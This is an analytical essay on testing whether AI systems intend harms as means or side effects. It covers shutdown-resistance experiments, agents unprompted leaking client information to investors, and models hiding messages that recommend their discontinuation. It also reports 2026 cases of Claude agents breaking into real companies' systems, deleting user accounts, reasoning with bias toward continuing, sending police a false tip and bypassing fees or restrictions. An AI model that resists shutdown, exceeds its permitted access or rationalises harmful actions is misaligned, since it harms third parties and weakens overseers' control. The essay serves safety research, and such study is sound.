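The recommender shows why this works. Provocative posts earn 2.2 clicks, and they still earn 2.2 after someone guarantees that users will be agitated, because those posts would have agitated them anyway. So if a perfect click-maximiser switches to another kind of post, that kind must now earn at least 2.2 clicks, which is the condition for belief-based intention. If another kind would now earn more than 2.2, the maximiser will switch to it. The theorem's second condition covers ties, where another kind earns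 exactly 2.2.

The table applies the test to four recommenders, all of which show provocative posts when nobody intervenes.

| What drives the recommender | Agitation guaranteed | Lost sleep guaranteed | Both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Helpful | Provocative | Helpful |
| Lost sleep | Provocative | Any post will do | Any post will do |
| Lost sleep first, then clicks | Provocative | Provocative | Helpful |
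| A fixed habit | Provocative | Provocative | Provocative |

The click-maximiser switches when agitation is guaranteed but not when lost sleep is, so it intends only the agitation, as it does under the belief-based definition. The result is reversed for the recommender that pursues lost sleep, but only because of the condition about ties. Once everyone is going to lose sleep, all three kinds of post serve its goal equally well, so without that condition it might keep showing provocative ones.

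The third recommender uses clicks to choose between posts that make users lose the same amount of sleep. If a tester guarantees only one outcome at a time, the recommender still has a reason to show provocative posts, so the tester would wrongly conclude that it shows them out of habit. The test reveals that the recommender intends both outcomes only when the tester guarantees both together.

The fixed habit never changes, so the test detects no intention behind it. Agitation may still be the reason the habit exists, as with the Q-learner that has stopped learning. The test gives the right result for the finished policy, which would not look for another way to agitate people if it ran out of provocative posts, but until then users are no better off than if the policy did intend to agitate them.

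### When the policy adapts imperfectly

A system can respond to a guarantee only if it has information about that guarantee. The recommender in the running example observes nothing, so the table assumes that someone tells it what will happen. Retraining the recommender on users who are always agitated would test the training process instead of the trained policy. Language models are easier to test because the tester can describe the new situation in the prompt, but the model still has to treat the description as true.

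Even a well-informed policy may respond badly. With agitation guaranteed, a recommender that sticks to provocative posts earns 2.2 clicks when it could earn 3.2, a regret of 1.0. If its regret is below 1.0, it must show something else at least some of the time, and the tester will notice. With lost sleep guaranteed, switching to helpful posts loses only 0.2 clicks. A recommender with a regret of 0.2 might switch just because a message about sleepless users makes it choose milder posts. The tester would then wrongly conclude that it had been keeping people awake on purpose. In this example, a much smaller mistake by the recommender can lead the tester to accuse it wrongly than to clear it wrongly.

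A tester can also prevent the outcome rather than guarantee it. This version corresponds to subtractive intent, so it can detect a reliance on agitation that guaranteeing the outcome would miss. Several recent experiments on language models are closer to this version, although their designers do not describe them that way.

### First verdicts, on CoinRun and GPT-4

*The Reasons that Agents Act* applies its definition of intention to CoinRun agents, which had learned either to run to the end of the level or to collect coins, depending on where the coins were in training. When researchers put a coin directly in front of the first kind of agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not been running there to get the coin. The second kind stopped going to the end, so it did intend to get the coin. A strict test would also try the coin in combination with other outcomes. The paper acknowledges that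 this is infeasible, and that its result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

The paper also tested GPT-4, a leading model at the time, in single conversations meant as demonstrations. They are now mainly of historical interest. In one, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get the user to seek help.

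In another experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. This control shows that GPT-4 did not stop merely because the user had named a fruit. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and moved on once the user had said it, as one would expect if "monkey" was a means.

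The last demonstration had no such control. A user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making an explosive, and GPT-4 provided it. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, which they named, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user had this knowledge. It may have led GPT-4 to recognise what the text was about, or to give avoiding harm more weight relative to being helpful. The paper discusses both explanations without settling which is right. Naming the explosive without claiming to know how to make it would have helped show whether the name alone was enough to cause the refusal.

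### Why did models avoid being shut down?

The same difficulty arose in a dispute over shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, gave models a series of easy maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) reports that some models interfered with the shutdown. They might have done so to survive or to finish the maths.

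Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tried to separate these explanations by running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of a similar environment.

| Version | Complied with shutdown |
|---|---|
| Shutdown announced during the task, without advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
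| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates how often the model resisted. In the first four versions, anything other than immediately asking for the next problem counted as non-compliance, including trying to submit the answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each.

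The last version comes closest to the test for behavioural intention. The model had already finished the maths, so it no longer needed to stay on to do them, and it stopped avoiding shutdown. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist as before. The versions with clearer instructions are weaker evidence on this point, because a model could value its survival and still obey an explicit order.

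Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance. Gemini's reasoning supports this, since it cited the need to complete the task or save progress whenever the model failed to comply after an advance warning. The researchers do not rule out a mild preference for survival. They also point out that the model may not have treated the threat as real. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and 89% of those with one, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

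Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their environment, it was less effective than their own wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Palisade's later paper, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Resistance varied widely between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions.

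A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that "ambiguity" misses what is worrying about the result. The commenter argued that the model worked out that being shut down would stop it from finishing its task and acted on that, and that an AI system with almost any goal might come to resist its developers in the same way. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown for the sake of an assigned task is much less worrying than a drive that persists across tasks, because developers can change the assignment or tell the model what takes priority. They disagree about how long such instructions will keep working, but both accept that the model avoided shutdown as a means of finishing its task. The experiment supports that reading and gives little reason to think that the model pursued survival for its own sake.

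### Tests with several possible reasons

A policy may have more than two possible reasons for its behaviour. In *Why did my model do that?* (2026), Aditya and Gerson studied an agent built on the open model Kimi K2.5. The agent had to improve a company's funding email, but the company's files showed that its main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the agent disclosed this to the investors without being asked. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero, so the material did trigger the behaviour. They then removed possible reasons for the disclosure one by one.

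Removing the ethical content reduced the disclosure rate from 65% to 35%. Removing either the concerns about the law or those about protecting investors changed the rate by only about 10 percentage points. The rate fell to about 3% only when several reasons were removed together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other reasons were gone. A tester who changed one thing at a time could miss some of the agent's reasons, as with the recommender that pursues both lost sleep and clicks.

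The disclosure rate also depended on the recipient. The agent disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake was one of the reasons, since ethical concern alone should have produced more similar rates. This inference is less secure than the one about ethical content, because changing the recipient also changes what people normally put in an email. Aditya and Gerson acknowledge that, in general, it is hard to know everything a change to a scenario alters.

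The agent's stated reasons would have been a poor substitute for these tests. It endorsed many motives at once and cited another motive more often than the ethical one, even though removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) warns that conflicting instructions and unintended nudges in a scenario can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is only an artefact of the setup. Investigating it will then uncover the nudge rather than the model's motive. The first shutdown experiments arguably had this problem.

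The largest study of this kind is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, the newest of which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 11 simulated workplaces, the models had opportunities to act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI system. The researchers randomly varied 12 features of each scenario, including whether the unwanted action would achieve its apparent purpose. Varying that feature is a version of the preventive test, because an assistant that hides the message in order to stay in use should stop hiding it when doing so can't affect whether the assistant is discontinued.

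This feature had only a small effect. Stating a goal in the prompt, or making the model's goal conflict with people's goals, had a much larger effect. Of the clear effects these two changes had in particular models and scenarios, 92% were increases in the unwanted behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models responded more to the prominent elements of a story than to the consequences of their actions. If so, much of the behaviour was closer to the fixed habit in the table than to the use of a means.

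They give two reasons for caution. They don't know whether the models noticed that an action would be futile, and the scenarios conveyed futility subtly, whereas they often discussed threats and conflicts over several paragraphs. Even a model that cared only about consequences would have ignored a guarantee it had overlooked.

A clear response can also be misleading. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and not sending it counted as misbehaviour. The Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to send it unless there was a conflict of goals. In the transcripts, they had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which a serious disagreement may justify, even though the pattern of failures looks like sabotage in pursuit of their own goal.

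Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a statistical problem. Suppose a researcher rewrites a scenario until a model misbehaves, then guarantees the outcome and finds that the misbehaviour declines. The original misbehaviour probably depended partly on luck or accidental wording, so almost any change to the scenario would have reduced it. To limit this problem, they tuned their scenarios on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, not on the one combination they expected to cause misbehaviour. They still had to tune the scenarios to get any misbehaviour, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

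### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

These tests require a guess about which outcomes to guarantee or prevent. Other researchers have tried to measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour as a whole. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose the following procedure:

1. Choose a utility that the system might be pursuing.
2. For each level of utility that a policy could reach, find the policy that reaches it while choosing as randomly as possible otherwise.
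3. Of these policies, take the one that best predicts the system's choices.
4. Score how much better it predicts them than a uniformly random guess.

For a single decision, the policies in the second step choose an option d with probability proportional to exp(β·E[U | d]), where a larger β means a stronger preference for options with higher utility. The score is the average log probability that the best such policy gives to the system's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese if it moves at random, 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and log 2 (about 0.69) if it always does.

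A recommender that has three options and always shows provocative posts scores log 3, or 1.10, for the goal of getting clicks. It also scores 1.10 for the goals of causing lost sleep and causing complaints, because provocative posts are the single best choice for each. Measuring its behaviour in training therefore does not help us choose among the three goals.

Adding situations in which the goals conflict does help. Suppose that in half of all cases users are agitated no matter what they read, and the recommender knows which cases these are. The scores are then as follows.

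| What drives the recommender | Score for clicks | Score for lost sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| Lost sleep | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| A fixed habit | 0.11 | 1.10 |

The measure now separates the first two recommenders, but it wrongly attributes a goal of keeping users awake to the recommender that shows provocative posts merely out of habit. A recommender with that goal would also choose provocative posts in every case, so no measure based on these choices could separate the two. We would need cases in which users lose sleep whichever post they see, or in which a different kind of post keeps them awake.

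MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects a target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the target, provided we allow any utility function over each. If posts could earn clicks only by agitating people, a recommender that pursued clicks would therefore score at least as high for agitation as for clicks. A high score for agitation shows that the recommender's behaviour fits that goal, but it doesn't show whether agitation is a means or the final goal.

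MacDermott and colleagues list other limits of the measure. It depends on which variables the analyst considers, and it can change when the system encounters different situations. Every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. They recommend reading a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and a low score does not prove that the system has no goal. Their experiments used only a small grid world.

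Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something different, which is how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They compare its performance with random choice and with what its abilities should allow:

(actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance)

A recommender that picks posts at random earns 1.4 clicks on average, and one that shows only helpful posts earns 2.0. If the second recommender can discover that provocative posts earn 2.2, it scores (2.0 − 1.4) / (2.2 − 1.4) = 0.75. If it can't, 2.0 is the best it can do and it scores 1. Its regret is 0.2 in both cases, but it falls short of its capabilities only in the first.

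In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. To assess the models' abilities, the researchers also asked them just to estimate a block's height. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating height was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but built its towers after measuring each one once. Most models did not fully use their abilities, and a prompt urging them to try hard helped only somewhat.

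These scores matter for the theorem about behavioural intention, which assumes that a system adapts optimally. If a model often fails to use its abilities, its failure to change course when an outcome is guaranteed is only weak evidence that it didn't intend that outcome. But the scores cover only goals stated in the prompt. A model that scores poorly at stacking blocks might be pursuing a goal it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short.

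### Is there a fact about what a policy pursues?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none of these measures can be objective. If a mouse runs towards cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always describe a goal in finer detail. They conclude that a score measures how well the observer's chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system. They also point out that the causal models behind such scores usually contain only one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

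They are equally sceptical about finding goals inside a system. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes, and a system's goal may depend partly on things outside it. For example, a mouse that looks for anything yellow is in effect looking for cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing around. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned, but did no better than chance.

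MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded part of this by treating scores as relative to the chosen variables. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings, provided researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

Most of this criticism does not undermine the question of whether a policy uses a particular harm as a means. We can observe that a recommender stops showing provocative posts once users are agitated anyway, even if we do not know whether it pursues clicks, revenue or its developers' approval. But the objection about detail still applies to the choice of which outcome to guarantee. If arousal and distress are separate outcomes, guaranteeing arousal might change the recommender's behaviour while guaranteeing distress does not, and a tester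 who uses one variable for both cannot discover this.

### Evidence from inside the model

Looking inside a model could help when changing the situation leaves several explanations open. In the translation case, for example, it would help to know whether GPT-4 had recognised the explosive before the user named it, and in the UK study, whether the models had noticed that an action was futile.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of evidence. The researchers had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small text mazes to a goal square. In one maze, a locked door blocked the path and the model had to fetch a key, which it did every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, so the key had mostly been a means. But when there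 were two equally short routes and one passed a useless key, the model took the key 67.3% of the time, so it also took keys for some other reason. The researchers suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

They then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model made many of its errors because it represented the maze inaccurately, not because it wasn't pursuing the goal. Some of the matches must be coincidences, though, because an inaccurate reconstruction will sometimes happen to favour the model's move.

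The test for behavioural intention assumes that the model and the tester understand the situation in the same way, and researchers could use a probe of this kind to check that assumption. If the probe showed that the model did not believe the ambulance was coming, the model's failure to change its advice would be weak evidence of what it intended.

A model may not act on a belief that can be read from it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions from which the probe had read the map did not change its moves. An internal version of the guarantee would require making a recommender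 represent its users as already agitated, without changing anything else it represents, and observing what it shows them. The researchers could not yet make such a precise change even in the much simpler maze experiments.

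## What does the criterion say about recent harms by AI agents?

Researchers invented most of the situations in the tests so far. But in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations, and their developer had transcripts of everything they did. The developer could replay a transcript up to a chosen moment, change something and let the model continue, which is close to the interventions in the definitions of intention.

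### Four intrusions

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers seven runs of cybersecurity exercises, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. All seven shared the setup of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model had to find a secret string called the flag and had internet access even though the prompt ruled it out. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. According to Anthropic's first report, from July, the exercises also did not prescribe a method.

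| Model | Problem with the exercise | What it took the real systems to be | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs of both a simulation and the real internet | Part of a simulation | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | The practice target shut down after 24 hours | Other competitors' targets, in a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped its attack |
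| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | A real company taking part in the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |

In the most aggressive of its four runs, Opus 4.7 downloaded user records and deleted a user's account.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. By then its researchers had interrupted replays to ask the models questions, edited the evidence in the transcripts, and used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. They found recklessness and biased reasoning,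 in which a model interprets evidence selectively in favour of continuing. They found no attempts to evade oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had internet access by design in that test, so a misconfiguration can't explain the actions.

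### Two diagrams of one intrusion

After its practice target shut down, the internal research model searched for the flag elsewhere and broke into a system that belonged to an unrelated company. An observer might draw the break-in like this:

- decision → entry → task score
- entry → harm to the owner

Entry lies on a path to utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on it. The harm has no outgoing arrow, so it counts as a side effect under the criterion. This distinction requires separate nodes for entry and harm, because merging them would make the harm part of the means.

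In its reasoning, the model had concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet, where the neighbouring systems were practice targets for other competitors. A diagram based on that conclusion would contain only the first line, decision → entry → task score, with no owner to harm.

The observer's diagram should also omit the arrow that lets entry affect the score, because an unrelated company's system would not have held the flag. Without that arrow, there is no incentive on entry either, and the whole break-in looks like a side effect. To explain why the model broke in, we need a diagram of the situation as the model represented it.

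*The Reasons that Agents Act* draws two diagrams for Louis, the driver who unknowingly ran over the uncle he meant to kill. In the diagram of the facts, the pedestrian and the uncle are the same person, so there is a path from running over the pedestrian to the death Louis wants. In the diagram of Louis's beliefs, they are two people, and this path is missing. With the research model, the path existed only in what the model took to be true, because it attacked a third party that it had mistaken for its target.

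The model's beliefs matter less for whether the harm was a means, since neither diagram of the break-in has a path from the harm to the score. But they do matter for whether the model foresaw the harm. The harm would fall under indirect intent if the model's diagram included an owner who would almost certainly suffer, but not if the diagram had no owner.

Opus 4.7 is an intermediate case. In replays, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. On average, it gave a 47% probability that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. Its diagram therefore included an owner who had probably agreed to the attack.

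Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript. Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read information. A more forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. So the model's behaviour depended much more on whether it had permission than on whether the company was real.

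### Why a side effect can still be reckless

A model that wrongly concludes that nobody will suffer may have had good reasons, or it may have ignored the evidence. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. For the research model's period of deliberation, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

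Follow-up questions sometimes made Mythos 5 less cautious. In one replay, it estimated a 5% probability that its target was real. When the researcher asked why it was going ahead anyway, its response called this estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. In 56% of the cases where its earlier output had acknowledged possible harm, it answered the same question by denying that any harm was possible. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of these cases.

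The recommender shows why an incentive doesn't measure this kind of recklessness. Suppose its designers deduct 1 click when real users lose sleep, but nothing when the users are simulated. If the recommender assigns probability q to its users being real, provocative posts are worth 2.2 − q clicks and helpful ones 2.0, so it will show provocative posts whenever q is below 20%.

At a probability of 5%, provocative posts are worth 2.15 clicks. If the evidence supports 80%, they are worth only 1.4, and a recommender that assessed the evidence fairly would show helpful posts. The fair and the careless recommender have the same diagram and the same incentive on sleep, but only the careless one keeps real users awake, because of a probability that the diagram doesn't contain.

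A recommender could also estimate correctly how likely its users are to be real, but give the harm too little weight. If it counted a user's lost sleep as equal to losing only 0.1 clicks, it would show provocative posts even if it assigned probability 1 to its users being real. Clearer evidence would therefore change the behaviour of a recommender that had the probability wrong, but not of this one.

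Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 suggest that a mistaken belief does not fully explain the model's actions. When it saw stronger signs of a real system just before committing to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays. It gave up its original route only when a line in the evidence stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

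A recommender that loses 0.21 clicks if real users lose sleep would behave similarly. If it assigned a 90% probability to its users being real, the expected loss would be 0.19 clicks, slightly less than the 0.2 it gains from provocative posts, so it would keep showing them. At 100%, the loss would be 0.21 clicks and it would switch away from those posts. The comparison is loose, because a model can write that a system might be real while giving that a probability below 90%. The unambiguous line may also have worked as a hint that the model should stop.

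### Could the convenient conclusion have been a means?

If a model would stop once it concluded that a system was real, then concluding that the system is simulated helps it continue. We can draw the model's reasoning as an earlier decision, with a path from that decision through the conclusion and the model's entry into the system to the task score. Training that rewards only the score would then admit an incentive to conclude that the system is simulated, and the biased reasoning itself could be a means to a higher score.

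Anthropic looked for this in its training data and found milder biased reasoning in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for five models. Most often, the model argued that the tests would not detect a violation. The rate did not rise during training, and for Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% to 2.0%. This is evidence against a strong incentive across training as a whole, although individual tasks may have rewarded such reasoning. Anthropic suggests that, because many training environments are simulations, its models may have become biased towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. It did not find a definite root cause.

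Two comparisons show that training can make such behaviour more or less likely. Anthropic trained another model from the same intermediate version of Mythos 5, with more tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks where it is rewarded for accepting failure. That model scored about 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. The second comparison used a simulated attack based on an incident involving OpenAI's models. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight production models tested never did.

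### A false tip and unpaid data

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe cases. Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

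According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip through a police department's web page about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. Anthropic concluded that the model had apparently only been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

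In a diagram of this case, submitting the form leads to a completed example task, and it may also mislead the police. No path leads from misleading the police to completing the task, so misleading them is a side effect if Anthropic's account is right. We could test that account by telling the model that the form was a dummy that nobody would read. If it submitted the same text just as often, deceiving the police was probably not why it submitted the form.

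In another case, the harm is harder to classify as a means or a side effect. During a statistics project, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. The agency's lost income was a side effect, because it did not help the project. But if the harm is that the model obtained data it had no right to, then the harm was a means of completing the project.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation implies the workaround is a means to completing the task, so the model should have no reason to use it when a permitted method works equally well.

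### The missing comparisons

Two changes to the situation would show more directly whether the models broke into real systems as a means to their task score. Anthropic does not report making either change, though it tried several related ones.

| Change | What we would expect if entry was only a means to the score | Result Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| The full score is already guaranteed | The model has no reason to break in | None |
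| A permitted route is at least as good | The model has no need to break in | None |
| The model may end an impossible task without a penalty | It has less reason to break in | The research model ended the task in 100% of replays from one point and 40% from a later one |
| A reminder limits the exercise to the systems named in the task | The effect depends on how the model weighs instructions against its score | Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |

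A tester could guarantee the score by replaying the transcript up to just before the break-in and adding a message saying that the model has already earned full marks. The session would have to stay open, because otherwise the model might treat the message as an instruction to finish. If the model still broke in, the score could not have been its only reason.

For the other test, an authorised machine would have to contain the flag and be slightly easier to search than the real company's system, because even a perfect score-maximiser might choose either if the two routes were equal. If a model still preferred the company's system, its preference would need another explanation, such as a habit or an interest in the system itself.

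The option to end the task without a penalty comes closest to these tests. It suggests that the research model did not value breaking in for its own sake. But the model also learned from the same instruction that its environment might have failed and that it was allowed to stop, and either could have changed its behaviour. The early Opus 4.6 provides similar evidence without any editing. It tried to abandon its task before the intrusion, but the command didn't work because of another misconfiguration. It tried seven more times during the session.

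The reminder results do not fit a pure score-maximiser very well. The instruction and the score were the same in each version, yet the reminder became much less effective after the model had acted for a few turns. Anthropic suspects that the model continues partly because it has already started. To that extent, the behaviour resembles a habit, and a guaranteed score might not have stopped it either.

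There is better evidence that harm to real owners was not a means. At the point where the research model had stopped its attack on a real company, it stopped again in 5.5% of replays. When the researchers made the company look fictitious, it never stopped. It was therefore at least as likely to continue the attack when there was apparently nobody to harm. In other replays, unambiguous evidence that the internet was real led it to look for simulated targets instead, which would make no sense if harming real owners had been a means.

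Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercises and ran it 150 times per model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The only solution in this version lay outside the permitted systems, so the results can't show whether the models would have preferred a permitted one. Adding an equally easy solution inside the permitted systems would test this without putting any real company at risk.
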